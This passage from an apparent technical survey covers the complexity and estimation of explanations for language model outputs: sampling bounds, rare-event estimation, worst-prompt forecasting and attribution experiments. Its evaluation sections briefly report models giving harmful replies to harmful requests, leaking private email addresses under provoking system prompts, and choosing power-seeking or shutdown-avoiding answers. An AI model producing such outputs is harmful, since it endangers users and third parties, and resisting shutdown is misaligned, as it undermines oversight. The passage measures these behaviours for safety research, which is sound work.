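Software can compute this probability without listing the texts. If $q_t$ is the probability that letter $t$ is b, then $q_{t+1} = 0.7\,q_t + 0.2\,(1 - q_t)$, which gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 in three steps. For the hundredth letter, a hundred such steps replace a sum over $2^{99}$ texts. This method, called dynamic programming, works because all texts that have reached the same state have the same probabilities for the letters that follow. The software can therefore add up the probabilities of those texts without storing how each text reached that state.

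The event can be more complicated if a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise it. The software then tracks the model's state and the machine's state together. Pachet and Roy explain that this method fails for autoregressive models in general because the next token can depend on the entire text so far. Their formula-testing model must store all $n$ bits to determine whether to stop, which takes $2^n$ states. A language model that reads only the last 1,000 tokens has a finite number of states, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are $50{,}000^{1000}$ of them.

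Even definition (d) is easy to check if the prompt determines a model's state and the number of states is small, which is also a derived result. The software computes the event's probability once for each state and marks the states in which it reaches τ. It then runs the same step-by-step calculation over the redrawn prompt to find the probability of ending in a marked state. In the two-letter model, the third letter is b with probability 0.35 if the prompt ends in a and 0.475 if it ends in b. With τ = 0.4 and a prompt that ends in b, only the last letter matters, and keeping it is enough. In a hidden Markov model, the same prompt can lead to several states with different weights, so the event's probability may differ for every prompt and marking states no longer works.

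For hidden Markov models, the choice of distance also affects how hard it is to compute. Kiefer notes that the sum of the squared differences between two models' probabilities takes polynomial time to compute, but the sum of the absolute differences is hard even to approximate. The squared version is easier because each square expands into products of probabilities, which dynamic programming can add up, whereas an absolute difference depends on which model gives the text more probability, and that can vary from text to text.

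Weighted automata generalise hidden Markov models. They assign a number to a sequence by multiplying the weights along each path through their states and adding up the results. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) shows how to compute Shapley values for these automata exactly in polynomial time when each replacement token depends only on the one before it. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average, over all sets of other features that could be kept, of the change in expected output when that feature joins the set. There are exponentially many such sets and replacement sequences, but the algorithm avoids listing them by combining automata and summing over their states. If the automaton's output is the probability of an event, the expected output with a set $S$ kept is the same average that the one-threshold definition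 compares with δ.

How the replacements are drawn can determine whether such a calculation is feasible. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) uses a hidden Markov model to generate the replacement tokens. If the replacements don't depend on the kept tokens, exact Shapley values for weighted automata can be computed in polynomial time. If the replacements must be probable given the kept tokens, the problem is #P-hard. The second method is harder to compute, but it avoids impossible inputs, such as the earlier user with a confirmed age and no account. For recurrent networks, the problem is coNP-hard even when one fixed sequence replaces the missing tokens.

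Short reasons can be hard to find even when averages are easy to compute. Weighted automata can represent decision trees, and Barceló and colleagues proved that finding a smallest strict reason for a decision tree is NP-complete. Marzouk and colleagues mention proposals to use weighted automata as simplified substitutes for neural networks. An exact explanation of such an automaton applies to the network only to the extent that the two match on the prompts in question.

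## What sampling and approximation can recover

The hardness results so far concern exact answers, but someone explaining a reply can usually accept an approximate one. Sampling can estimate, with little computation, how often a given set of prompt tokens preserves the output, unless that output is rare. It does little to help find a small set that preserves the output.

### Leaving borderline cases open

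Wäldchen and colleagues define a gap version of their problem, with a margin γ. The algorithm must answer yes if some set of at most $k$ features preserves the label with probability at least δ, and no if every such set does so with probability below δ − γ. Otherwise, either answer is correct. For example, with δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the algorithm may answer either way if the best set preserves the label with probability 0.85. This looser requirement matters little because the choice of δ was already somewhat arbitrary.

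Sampling can now test any one set. The software fixes the features in the set, redraws the others $n$ times, and accepts the set if the label stays the same in at least a δ − γ/2 share of the trials. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to be from its true mean, limits the probability of a wrong verdict to $e^{-n\gamma^2/2}$. For γ = 0.1, 220 samples bring this below 1/3 and 600 bring it below 5%, however many features the input has. Checking a set is then in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve correctly in polynomial time with probability at least 2/3. The whole gap problem is therefore in NP^BPP instead of NP^PP.

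The search stays hard, since Wäldchen and colleagues prove that their limit on approximating the size of the smallest reason also holds with the gap. In the earlier construction with 10,001 extra bits, if the formula has no solution, any set of fewer than 10,000 bits preserves the output with probability at most 1/4. This is too far below δ = 0.9 for leeway near δ to matter.

Trying every set quickly becomes impractical. A prompt of 100 tokens has 161,700 sets of three tokens. Being 95% sure that all the verdicts are right takes about 3,000 samples per set, or 485 million runs of the model. The same prompt has 17 trillion sets of ten tokens.

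Sampling also handles the nested thresholds of definition (d), which requires an event such as refusal to have probability at least τ for a share δ of the redrawn prompts. This report's own calculation, which is not a published result, uses a margin of 0.1 for both thresholds. For each redrawn prompt, the software generates 922 replies and passes the prompt if the share of refusals is at least τ − 0.05. It then misclassifies a prompt at most 1% of the time if the prompt's true refusal probability is at least τ or below τ − 0.1. With 937 redrawn prompts, the software can distinguish with 95% confidence between the case where at least a share δ of prompts have a refusal probability of at least τ and the case where less than a share δ − 0.1 have a refusal probability of at least τ − 0.1.

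The nested check takes about 864,000 replies for one set of tokens. Checking the average probability of refusal with the same margin takes 600, because each redrawn prompt needs only one reply. The exact versions of these two checks are in different complexity classes, PP^PP and PP. The gap versions are both in BPP, but the nested check still needs about 1,400 times as many replies.

### Estimating the distance between two distributions

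Definition (e) compares whole output distributions by their total variation distance. Computing this distance exactly can be as hard as counting. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2022) shows that two exact distances are enough to work out how many outcomes have a given probability. An estimate is much easier if the software can both draw texts and compute their probabilities. Let $p$ be the distribution for the original prompt and $q$ the one for a changed prompt. Then

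$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \sum_y \max\big(0,\, p(y) - q(y)\big) = E_{y \sim p}\left[\max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right)\right].$$

The software samples many texts from the model under the original prompt, computes each text's probability under both prompts, uses these to calculate the value in the brackets, and averages the results. It doesn't need to sample texts from $q$, because the total probability that some texts gain when the prompt changes equals the total that others lose.

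Adding "for my music class" to the lyrics request lowered the probability of "I" from 0.4 to 0.1, raised that of "Here" from 0.1 to 0.4, and left "Sorry" at 0.5. The bracket is 0 for "Sorry" and "Here", and 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75 for "I". Since "I" had probability 0.4 before the addition, the average is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, which is the correct distance.

Each value lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. Estimating the average to within ε with 95% confidence takes $\ln(40)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ samples, which is 738 for ε = 0.05. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) proves a general version that tolerates small errors in the scores. *Approximating the total variation distance between spin systems* (2025) uses the same estimator for models from statistical physics. The number of samples does not depend on the length of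 the texts or the number of possible texts. KL divergence has no such guarantee, because the logarithm of $p(y)/q(y)$ has no upper limit and a few texts can dominate the average.

Scoring is essential because comparing batches of replies alone can make identical distributions look almost completely different. If a prompt leads to 38,000 equally likely texts, two batches of 738 replies to it would have only about 14 texts in common. If the service doesn't reveal token probabilities, people can group replies under labels instead. For two labels, such as refusing and complying, the distance is the difference between the two prompts' refusal rates, and 1,476 replies to each prompt give the same accuracy of 0.05.

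### Why rare outputs escape

An error of 0.05 is acceptable when estimating a refusal rate of 60%, but it is far too large when estimating the rate of an output that appears once in a million replies. If an event has probability $p$, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. This chance falls to 5% when $np$ reaches $\ln 20$, so seeing the event at least once with 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ samples. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the same dependence on $1/p$. Estimating the probability to within a tenth of its value takes far more samples.

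| Probability of the event | Samples to see it once (95% confidence) | Samples to estimate it within 10% (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 38,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 3.8 million |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 384 million |

Strict reasons have the same problem. Preserving a 1,000-token text with probability 0.9 requires each token to stay the same with probability 0.9999 (see the section on single tokens and full sequences). Confirming this for one token with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 redrawn prompts without a single change. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies even rarer cases, in which greedy decoding picks a particular token for between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs, so explaining only one token doesn't avoid the problem.

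Rare outputs matter because people use language models so much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out that a harmful output with probability one in a million would appear about once a day in a service that handles a million queries daily. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models, first with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times each at temperature 1. A judge model classified the replies as harmful or not.

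| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An explanation of the refusal under greedy decoding would not cover the harmful responses that most of these models sometimes give to the same request. Across 10,000 attempts, the judge may have mislabeled some responses as harmful.

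Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing from a different model in which the event is common. Each harmful text $y$ gets weight $p(y)/q(y)$, where $p$ is now the model under study and $q$ the substitute. If harmful texts have probability 0.0001 under $p$ and 0.5 under $q$, half of the samples are harmful and their average weight is 0.0002, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001. Angell and colleagues made the substitute by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations to push it towards harmful replies. They also mixed in the original model's probabilities, or switched back to it after the first few tokens, to keep the weights from varying too much. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

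The method needs a substitute that can produce every kind of harmful text the original can. If the substitute almost never writes one kind, a run of a few hundred samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the original model, periodically shifting the sampling towards unfinished texts in which the event seems likely, judging by the model's internal activations.

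Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. So even when keeping certain words fixed preserves the refusal in almost every sample, redrawing the other words may greatly change the risk of a harmful reply.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

Researchers can also study rare behaviour by extrapolating from prompts that are already somewhat risky. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. They then predict the highest such probability in a much larger set of prompts.

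Jones and colleagues transform each elicitation probability $p$ into the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores grow linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has probability $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has probability $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is $10^{-2.7}$, or 1 in 460, for 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1.8}$, or 1 in 60, for 100,000.

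Their tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used three targets. The first was the probability of a specific sentence of instructions, and the second was the probability of a keyword in that sentence, given the words before it. The model can compute either in a single pass. The third was the probability that a reply contained the keyword anywhere. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but estimating it took 100 to 500 sampled replies per prompt. Most of the experiments used the first two targets.

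Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also tested how system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before users arrive, affected answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average.

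These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. People who adapt their attacks would violate that assumption. The forecasts also depend heavily on ten data points. The largest tests extended the line by a factor of 1,000, so forecasts for billions of prompts are untested.

### Bounds that are always true

Sampling gives an estimate that is probably close to the true probability that a reply meets a requirement, while some tools calculate bounds that are certain to contain it. *BEAVER* does this by exploring the tree of possible replies. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished text and runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. When a text is complete, a fixed test checks whether it meets the requirement. The lower bound is the total probability of the texts that passed, and the upper bound is 1 minus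 the total probability of the texts that failed.

Suppose the tool has explored part of the tree for the lyrics request. The refusals it found have a total probability of 0.60, and the replies containing the lyrics have a total probability of 0.05. The refusal rate must then be between 0.60 and 0.95, and more exploration can only narrow this range. The paper proves that always expanding the most probable unfinished text resolves every text above a chosen probability with the fewest possible model runs.

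The tests covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and used 300 prompts per task. A prompt counted as risky if the reply had a probability above 0.1 of violating the requirement. For Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER proved that 279 of the 300 toxicity prompts were risky. A comparison method that added up the exact probabilities of randomly drawn replies proved this for only 34, partly because drawing the same reply twice adds nothing to the total. On other tasks, many prompts remained undecided, including 146 of 300 when Qwen3-30B completed code.

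BEAVER can also check a version of definition (d). In a task on leaking private email addresses, the 300 prompts were random combinations of a request and a system prompt designed to provoke a violation. Guaranteed bounds replaced the inner sampling, so only the choice of prompts was random. With 95% confidence, every model had a probability above 0.1 of leaking an address for at least 42% of such prompts. Holding the request fixed and varying only the system prompt would test whether the request is a reason for the leak.

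Exploring the tree doesn't solve the problem of rare outputs. To prove that an event has probability below one in a million, the tool must resolve all but a millionth of the total probability. On the toxicity task, the average gap between the bounds for Qwen3-4B was still 0.22, even though replies were limited to 32 tokens. The number of texts to explore grows rapidly with length, and the method requires access to the model's token probabilities.

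Proving that a rare event is possible is easier than ruling it out. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree for harmful texts and add up their probabilities. The sum is a valid lower bound however they search, so they use the model's internal activations to guide the search. They assume that a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows, which lets them count all its continuations at once. Plain sampling gives a lower bound of zero until it finds a harmful reply. In their example, sampling the same prompt produced no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.

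### Reasons averaged over many inputs

Better measurements do not make the search for a reason easier, but a change in the question can. Bassan and colleagues compare reasons for one input, which they call local, with global reasons, which are sets of features that work well on average across inputs. A set $S$ is a global δ-sufficient reason if

$$E_x\big[P(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S)\big] \ge \delta,$$

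where $x$ and $z$ come from the same distribution. The request filter from the first section, with fair coin flips for all three features, shows how this changes the problem.

| Features kept | Local: probability of approval for (1, 1, 1) | Global: average probability of the same decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| $x_1$ | 0.75 | 0.563 |
| $x_3$ | 0.25 | 0.813 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 0.625 |
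| $x_1, x_3$ | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

Keeping the restricted-term feature $x_3$ makes approval of this one request less likely but makes decisions more predictable overall. Bassan and colleagues prove that keeping more features never lowers the global value, so dropping one feature at a time finds a subset-minimal global reason. If the distribution is a fixed dataset of recorded inputs, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. Finding a subset-minimal reason for a neural network on a single input is NP-hard even over such a dataset. Some functions have exponentially many subset-minimal global reasons.

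Their theorems cover deterministic classifiers. They apply directly to a language model with greedy decoding or fixed random draws if each distinct output counts as a label and the prompts have comparable features, such as the slots of a template. With free-form prompts, the first few words may identify each prompt in the dataset uniquely. Keeping those words then trivially preserves every output, because no other prompt in the dataset shares them.

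Part of the argument still works for a model that samples its replies, using an extension we derive here. We replace "the same label" with the probability that one reply to $x$ and one reply to $z$ have the same label. The global value is then the average of $\sum_k \bar p_S(k)^2$, where $\bar p_S(k)$ is the average probability of label $k$ among prompts with the same kept features. Keeping another feature splits each group of prompts into smaller ones, and the average of the squares is never less than the square of the average, so the value still never falls. However, it may stay below δ even when the whole prompt is kept. For example, if the only labels are "refusal" and "other" and the model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, two replies to that prompt have the same label only 82% of the time.

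The argument fails for definition (e), which accepts any distribution within a distance ε. Suppose the refusal rate is 0.8 or 1.0 with equal probability when a certain bit is 0, and always 0.9 when it is 1. With ε = 0.1, the refusal rates of two random prompts are close enough with probability 0.875, but this falls to 0.75 if the prompts must share the bit. Sampling also introduces errors, and Bassan and colleagues leave open how to guarantee minimality when the probabilities are only estimates.

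A global reason also may not explain an individual output. It can identify which slots in a template usually affect refusals, but it may omit the slot that mattered for one user's request.

### Explaining a number instead of a label

An explanation of the probability of refusal may need to show how much each feature raised or lowered it. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) study models whose inputs are features equal to −1 or +1 and whose output $f(x)$ is between −1 and 1. Their explanation is a list of weights $w$, at most $k$ of which are nonzero, such that $w \cdot x$ exactly equals $f(x)$ for the input $x$ being explained.

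An explanation is judged by its relevance error, the average of $(f(z) - f(x))^2/4$ over inputs $z$ with the same weighted sum as $x$. If $f$ is a refusal probability rescaled to run from −1 to 1, this is the average squared change in that probability, so an error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical change of 0.1. Deciding whether a list of at most $k$ weights can achieve a given relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so the problem remains hard when the output is a number instead of a label.

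Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise a substitute, the fidelity error, which is the average of $(w \cdot z - f(z))^2/4$ over all redrawn inputs. This is easier to estimate because the software can use every sample, including those with a different weighted sum. In their replacement distribution, each feature independently keeps its value with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\sigma})$. At σ = 0 this is a fair coin flip, and larger values of σ keep the redrawn inputs closer to the original. They prove that

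$$\text{relevance error} \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}.$$

The factor comes from the probability that all $k$ features with nonzero weights keep their values, which is at least $(1 + e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$. The inputs that determine the relevance error make up at least this share of the redrawn inputs, so their average error is at most $(1 + e^{-\sigma})^{k}$ times the overall average.

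For $k = 3$, the factor is 8 at σ = 0 and about 1.46 at σ = 2. A fidelity error of 0.1 therefore limits the relevance error to 0.8 at σ = 0 and about 0.146 at σ = 2. The tighter guarantee applies to a narrower question, because each feature has only a 12% chance of changing at σ = 2. For $k = 10$, the factor is 1,024 at σ = 0 and about 3.6 at σ = 2.

The bound holds in only one direction. An explanation can have a low relevance error but a high fidelity error if its weighted sum predicts poorly on other inputs, so minimising fidelity error may miss good explanations. Finding the best $k$ weights for a given sample is also NP-hard. Koriche and colleagues solve small and medium cases exactly with an optimisation program and use a faster approximate method for larger ones. For a language model, each value $f(z)$ would have to be estimated from sampled replies, unless the target is a single token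 or a specified text that the model can score directly.

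## Experiments that change the target while the model stays the same

Researchers have explained single tokens, full texts and final answers in real models, but usually one at a time. Only a few experiments change the target while keeping the model, prompts and explanation method the same.

### Short contexts that preserve one token

Vafa and colleagues set out to find the smallest part of the context that still leads the model to predict the same word. This problem is NP-hard, so their method starts with no words and adds them one at a time. At each step it adds the context word that most raises the probability of the predicted word, and it stops once that word is the model's top prediction. In their illustration, the method is explaining "bark" and has already kept "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, compared with 0.13 for "hungry", 0.04 for "the" and 0.03 for "and",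 so the method keeps "loud".

The method tries only 679 additions to find a seven-word reason in a 100-word context. But it never removes a word, so the final reason can include words that later additions made unnecessary.

Vafa and colleagues tested how much longer this makes the reasons by giving GPT-2 prompts built from fifteen templates. In one template, the narrator lands in Japan, mentions a dream about a grandmother, and is then "staying in the capital", which GPT-2 completes with "Tokyo". The dream is a distractor, and they used only prompts for which GPT-2 made the same prediction without the distractor. GPT-2 had received the extra training on incomplete texts described earlier.

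The reasons had 7.1 tokens on average. The other methods ranked the tokens by gradients or attention weights and added them in that order until the prediction returned, which took between 14.5 and 38.0 tokens. For 40 prompts, the researchers found the shortest possible reason by exhaustive search. Their method's reasons were 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible, and the other methods' were 2.6 to 7.4 times as long.

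Every reason contained the key word, such as "Japan", but 57% also included at least one word from the distractor, a passage that made no difference to GPT-2's prediction. These reasons are still sufficient, so a word's presence in a sufficient reason doesn't prove that the word was necessary for the prediction. The share depends on the task. When Vafa and colleagues joined pairs of unrelated sentences and their translations, only 9% of the reasons for a translated word included a source word from the wrong sentence.

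The method's reasons also differed from people's. For 107 story passages, one person ranked the words by how informative they were, and a second person saw the words in that order until guessing the passage's last word. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the method's reasons scored 0.35 for overlap with the words people needed, compared with 0.28 for the best alternative method.

Each reason explains one word, so a 100-word reply needs 100 searches. Simply merging the reasons wouldn't explain the reply in terms of the prompt, because many of them will contain words the model wrote itself.

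### How much credit the model's own words receive

Nguyen measured how much an explanation of a token changes when the model's own earlier words cannot be part of it. The experiment used an attribution method called Integrated Gradients. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The method starts with all embeddings at zero, moves them gradually to their real values, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each one along the way:

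$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x_0 + \alpha (x - x_0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $x$ contains the real embeddings, $x_0$ contains the zeros, and $f$ is the logit of the token the model wrote. In theory, the scores $A_i$ add up to $f(x) - f(x_0)$, the total change in the logit.

The model was OLMoE-1B-7B, which passes each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. It answered 120 questions from a public dataset, using greedy decoding and at most 16 tokens per answer. When every token could receive credit, the average shares were as follows.

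| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| The model's own earlier words | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt | 10% |
| Formatting tokens of the chat template | 36% |

Much of the formatting tokens' share went to the marker at the start of the text, which attracts attention in many models although it carries no content. The model's own words accounted for 45% of the share that did not go to formatting tokens.

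Nguyen then held the generated words at their real values throughout, so that only the prompt could receive credit. This also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. On average, the two lists of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens overlapped by 56%. The rankings probably differ because the first version fades in the generated words along with the prompt, so it measures the prompt's effect partly while the generated words are incomplete.

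In Nguyen's example of the self-attribution fallacy, a developer finds an invented fact in a model's summary of a document. The attribution map for the token that states this fact gives most of the credit to the summary's preceding words and little to the document. The map only shows what helped to predict the token given those preceding words, but the developer may wrongly conclude that the document played no part and look for a fault in how the model continues its own text. If the developer instead holds the preceding words fixed and limits credit to the document, the map may point to a misleading passage.

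Holding the reply's words fixed leaves out part of the prompt's influence. In the earlier example, the prompt asks for a French translation of "The dog is black". Once the model has written "Le chien est", those words already show that the reply is in French, so an explanation of "noir" may attribute little to the instruction to translate. Without that instruction, however, the whole reply would probably have been in English. To capture this influence, an experiment must either let the earlier words of the reply change or explain those words too.

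The correlation of 0.63 is hard to interpret as the size of the target's effect, because other choices reordered the prompt tokens just as much. When Nguyen explained the same token through its logit, its probability and its log probability, the correlations between the resulting rankings were between 0.47 and 0.62. The shares of credit are also approximate. In a test on 60 questions, the scores missed the total change in the logit by 47%, even with 200 steps along the path, mainly because the model switched experts between steps. Keeping the choice of experts fixed reduced the gap to 17%. The rankings were still informative, since deleting tokens in ranked order lowered the logit faster than deleting them in random order for 91% of the explained tokens.

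All these numbers come from one attribution method and short answers. In a long reply, the model's own words make up much more of the context, and their share of the attribution could be quite different. Both measured versions explain single tokens. Nguyen also defines a version for the full reply and illustrates it with the French sentence, but the measurements do not include it.

### Scoring the original reply or writing a new one

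To explain a full reply, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *JoPA*, search for the $k$ prompt tokens whose removal most reduces the probability of the original text. If $x_{-R}$ is the prompt without the set $R$, they look for

$$\max_{|R| = k}\; \big[\,p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{-R})\,\big].$$

The smallest set of words whose removal matters is like a contrastive reason in that it contains words the reply depends on, and it can differ in size from a sufficient reason. In one example from the literature, a user asks for a story about a doctor and his patient. If either noun is missing, the model can infer it from the other. Suppose the reply has probability 0.010 if at least one noun remains and 0.001 if both are gone. Removing either noun alone has no effect, so a method that tests words one at a time gives both a score of zero. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.009. The smallest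 set whose removal matters therefore contains both nouns, while the smallest sufficient reason needs only one of them.

Chang and colleagues start with the set of $k$ tokens that have the largest gradients, then repeatedly swap a token in the set for one outside it. They keep a swap if it makes the original reply less likely. This method finds good sets quickly but does not guarantee the best one.

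They tested the search on two chat models with 7 billion parameters, using about 110 prompts from each of three datasets and removing three tokens from each prompt. They then computed how probable the original reply remained. They also generated a new reply and compared its meaning with the original's, on a scale where 1 means the same. These are the results for Llama 2.

| Prompts | Tokens removed | Probability of the original reply, relative to the full prompt | Similarity of the new reply to the original |
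|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | three at random | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| General instructions | three found by the search | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| News | three at random | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| News | three found by the search | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Counselling | three at random | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Counselling | three found by the search | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The two measures rank the datasets differently. Removing the tokens found by the search reduced the original reply's probability least for the counselling prompts, but the new replies to those prompts differed most from the originals. Removing three important words from a prompt can therefore leave the old reply nearly as likely as before, even though the model now writes something quite different.

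Some of that difference has little to do with the chosen words, since removing three random tokens from a counselling prompt lowered the similarity to 0.79. *Compared to What?* (2026) discusses this problem for any experiment that edits a prompt and observes the output. Models may react to any edit, even one that leaves the meaning unchanged, so researchers need to compare an edit's effect with the effect of meaning-preserving edits to the same prompts. Removing random tokens is only a rough version of this comparison, because a random token can also carry meaning.

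Chang and colleagues also compared their search with a method that scores each token separately. For Llama 2 on news, removing the separately scored tokens left the original reply's relative probability at 0.91, while the joint search brought it down to 0.60. In the other five combinations of model and dataset, the joint search lowered it by only 0.03 to 0.07 more. Joint effects like the one in the doctor and patient example therefore exist in real prompts, but in most of these combinations they made little difference to the average. The experiment compares search methods for the same target, so it can't show how the chosen tokens would differ if the target were a single token.

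*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares targets more directly. Its framework, MExGen, scores each part of a document by removing parts and measuring the effect on the model's output. This requires turning the output into a number, and the paper tests six ways to do so. One is the average log-probability of the original reply's tokens given the shortened document. The other five generate a new reply from the shortened document and use another model to measure how closely it matches the original reply, for example by comparing the meanings of the words.

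In their illustration, a model answers a question about Beyoncé's birthplace with "She was born and raised in Houston". When the passage is shortened and the model replies "She was born in Houston", the new reply scores 0.4 for similarity to the original. When the birthplace is missing and the model replies that the answer is not in the context, the score is 0.01. Someone who only wants to know why the model named Houston would count the second reply as unchanged, because it gives the same answer. Similarity to the original wording therefore differs from an outcome distribution that groups replies by their answer.

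In the comparison by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a 306-million-parameter model summarised 1,000 news articles, and a 770-million-parameter model answered questions about 1,000 passages. The table shows how similar the resulting rankings of the input's parts were, along with Nguyen's results.

| Study | What changed | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, answers | Whether generated words could receive credit | 0.63 |
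| Nguyen, answers | Which score represented the same token | 0.47 to 0.62 |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues, summaries | Probability of the original text or similarity of a new text | 0.43 to 0.58 |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues, summaries | Which similarity measure | 0.68 to 0.95 |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues, answers | Probability of the original text or similarity of a new text | 0.44 to 0.47 |
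| Monteiro Paes and colleagues, answers | Which similarity measure | 0.77 to 0.89 |

The studies used different models and attribution methods, so the relevant comparisons are within each study. Replacing the probability of the original text with any of the similarity measures changed the ranking much more than replacing one similarity measure with another. This is the best evidence from these experiments that the choice of target has its own effect, beyond the general sensitivity of attribution scores. But part of the effect may arise simply because the log-probability responds to every small change in the input, while a newly generated text often stays exactly the same and then changes all at once.

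It's less clear which target people should prefer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of each article and measured the effect in several ways. Each ranking generally did best on the measure that produced it, but the ranking based on log-probability did well on all of them, so they recommend it whenever a model's probabilities are available. But when 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of summaries, 57% thought one of the similarity measures better explained how the model had produced the summary, and 35% chose the log-probability. The majority may have been thinking about the summary's meaning rather than its exact wording. The survey used only ten articles and measured perceived rather than actual accuracy.

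### Following the final answer through a text

The methods so far use one reply for each version of the prompt. To explain how often a model gives a certain answer, researchers have to generate several. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this kind. A model is asked how many hours two people need for a 360-piece puzzle, and it answers "1" in all five attempts. When the researchers remove the part of the prompt that requires converting the result to hours, the model usually answers 60, the number of minutes, and once 30. They repeat this for each of three parts of the prompt and find the one whose removal changes the answer most often, counting only changes in the final answer and not in the wording of the reasoning. With five attempts per version, the estimated rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

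Bigelow and colleagues, whose Forking Paths method the section on definitions introduced, change the model's own text instead of the prompt. They start with one greedy reply and stop at every token. At each stop they consider every next token $w$ with a probability of at least 5%, generate 30 continuations from it, and record the final answers. The outcome distribution at token $t$ gives answer $k$ the probability

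$$o_t(k) = \sum_w p(w \mid x, y_{<t})\; o_{t,w}(k),$$

where $o_{t,w}(k)$ is the probability of answer $k$ if the next token is $w$. Plotted from the first token to the last, these distributions show how the likely answer changes as the text grows. A statistical test then looks for sudden shifts by comparing a curve that contains at least one break with a curve that has none.

Bigelow and colleagues studied GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. For one question from the HotpotQA dataset, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first part of the reply, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At token 34 the model began to name the actress and wrote "Mia". From there, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967.

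The explanation of this error depends on the target. The model's confidence in Mia Sara was almost 100% when measured at the last token and about 40% at the first. Someone who explained the final answer with all the earlier text held fixed would probably find that the model was repeating a name it had already written. An explanation of the outcome distribution has to account for the choice at token 34. Greedy decoding also led to a less likely answer here, because "Mia" was the most probable next token even though the model had been more likely to end on Robin Tunney.

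A token's probability limits how far the token can shift the outcome distribution. The bound below is derived here and is not a published result. If the model writes a token that had probability $p$, the outcome distribution before the token is a mixture of the distribution after it, with weight $p$, and the distribution after all the alternatives, with weight $1 - p$. The total variation distance between the distributions before and after the token is therefore at most $1 - p$. A token with probability 0.99 can shift the distribution by at most 0.01, so a sudden shift is only possible where the model was unsure what to write next. In a physics question that Bigelow and colleagues describe, the shift came when the model wrote the first digit of its result. The digit 9 had a probability of 54% and 8 had 29%, so writing 9 could shift the distribution by at most 0.46.

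Uncertainty about a token is not enough to cause a shift, because the alternatives may be synonyms. Shifts are also hard to predict from the text. In a maths problem about electricity, two of them came at opening parentheses, before details that the solution didn't need. At the second parenthesis, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote "(" or "by".
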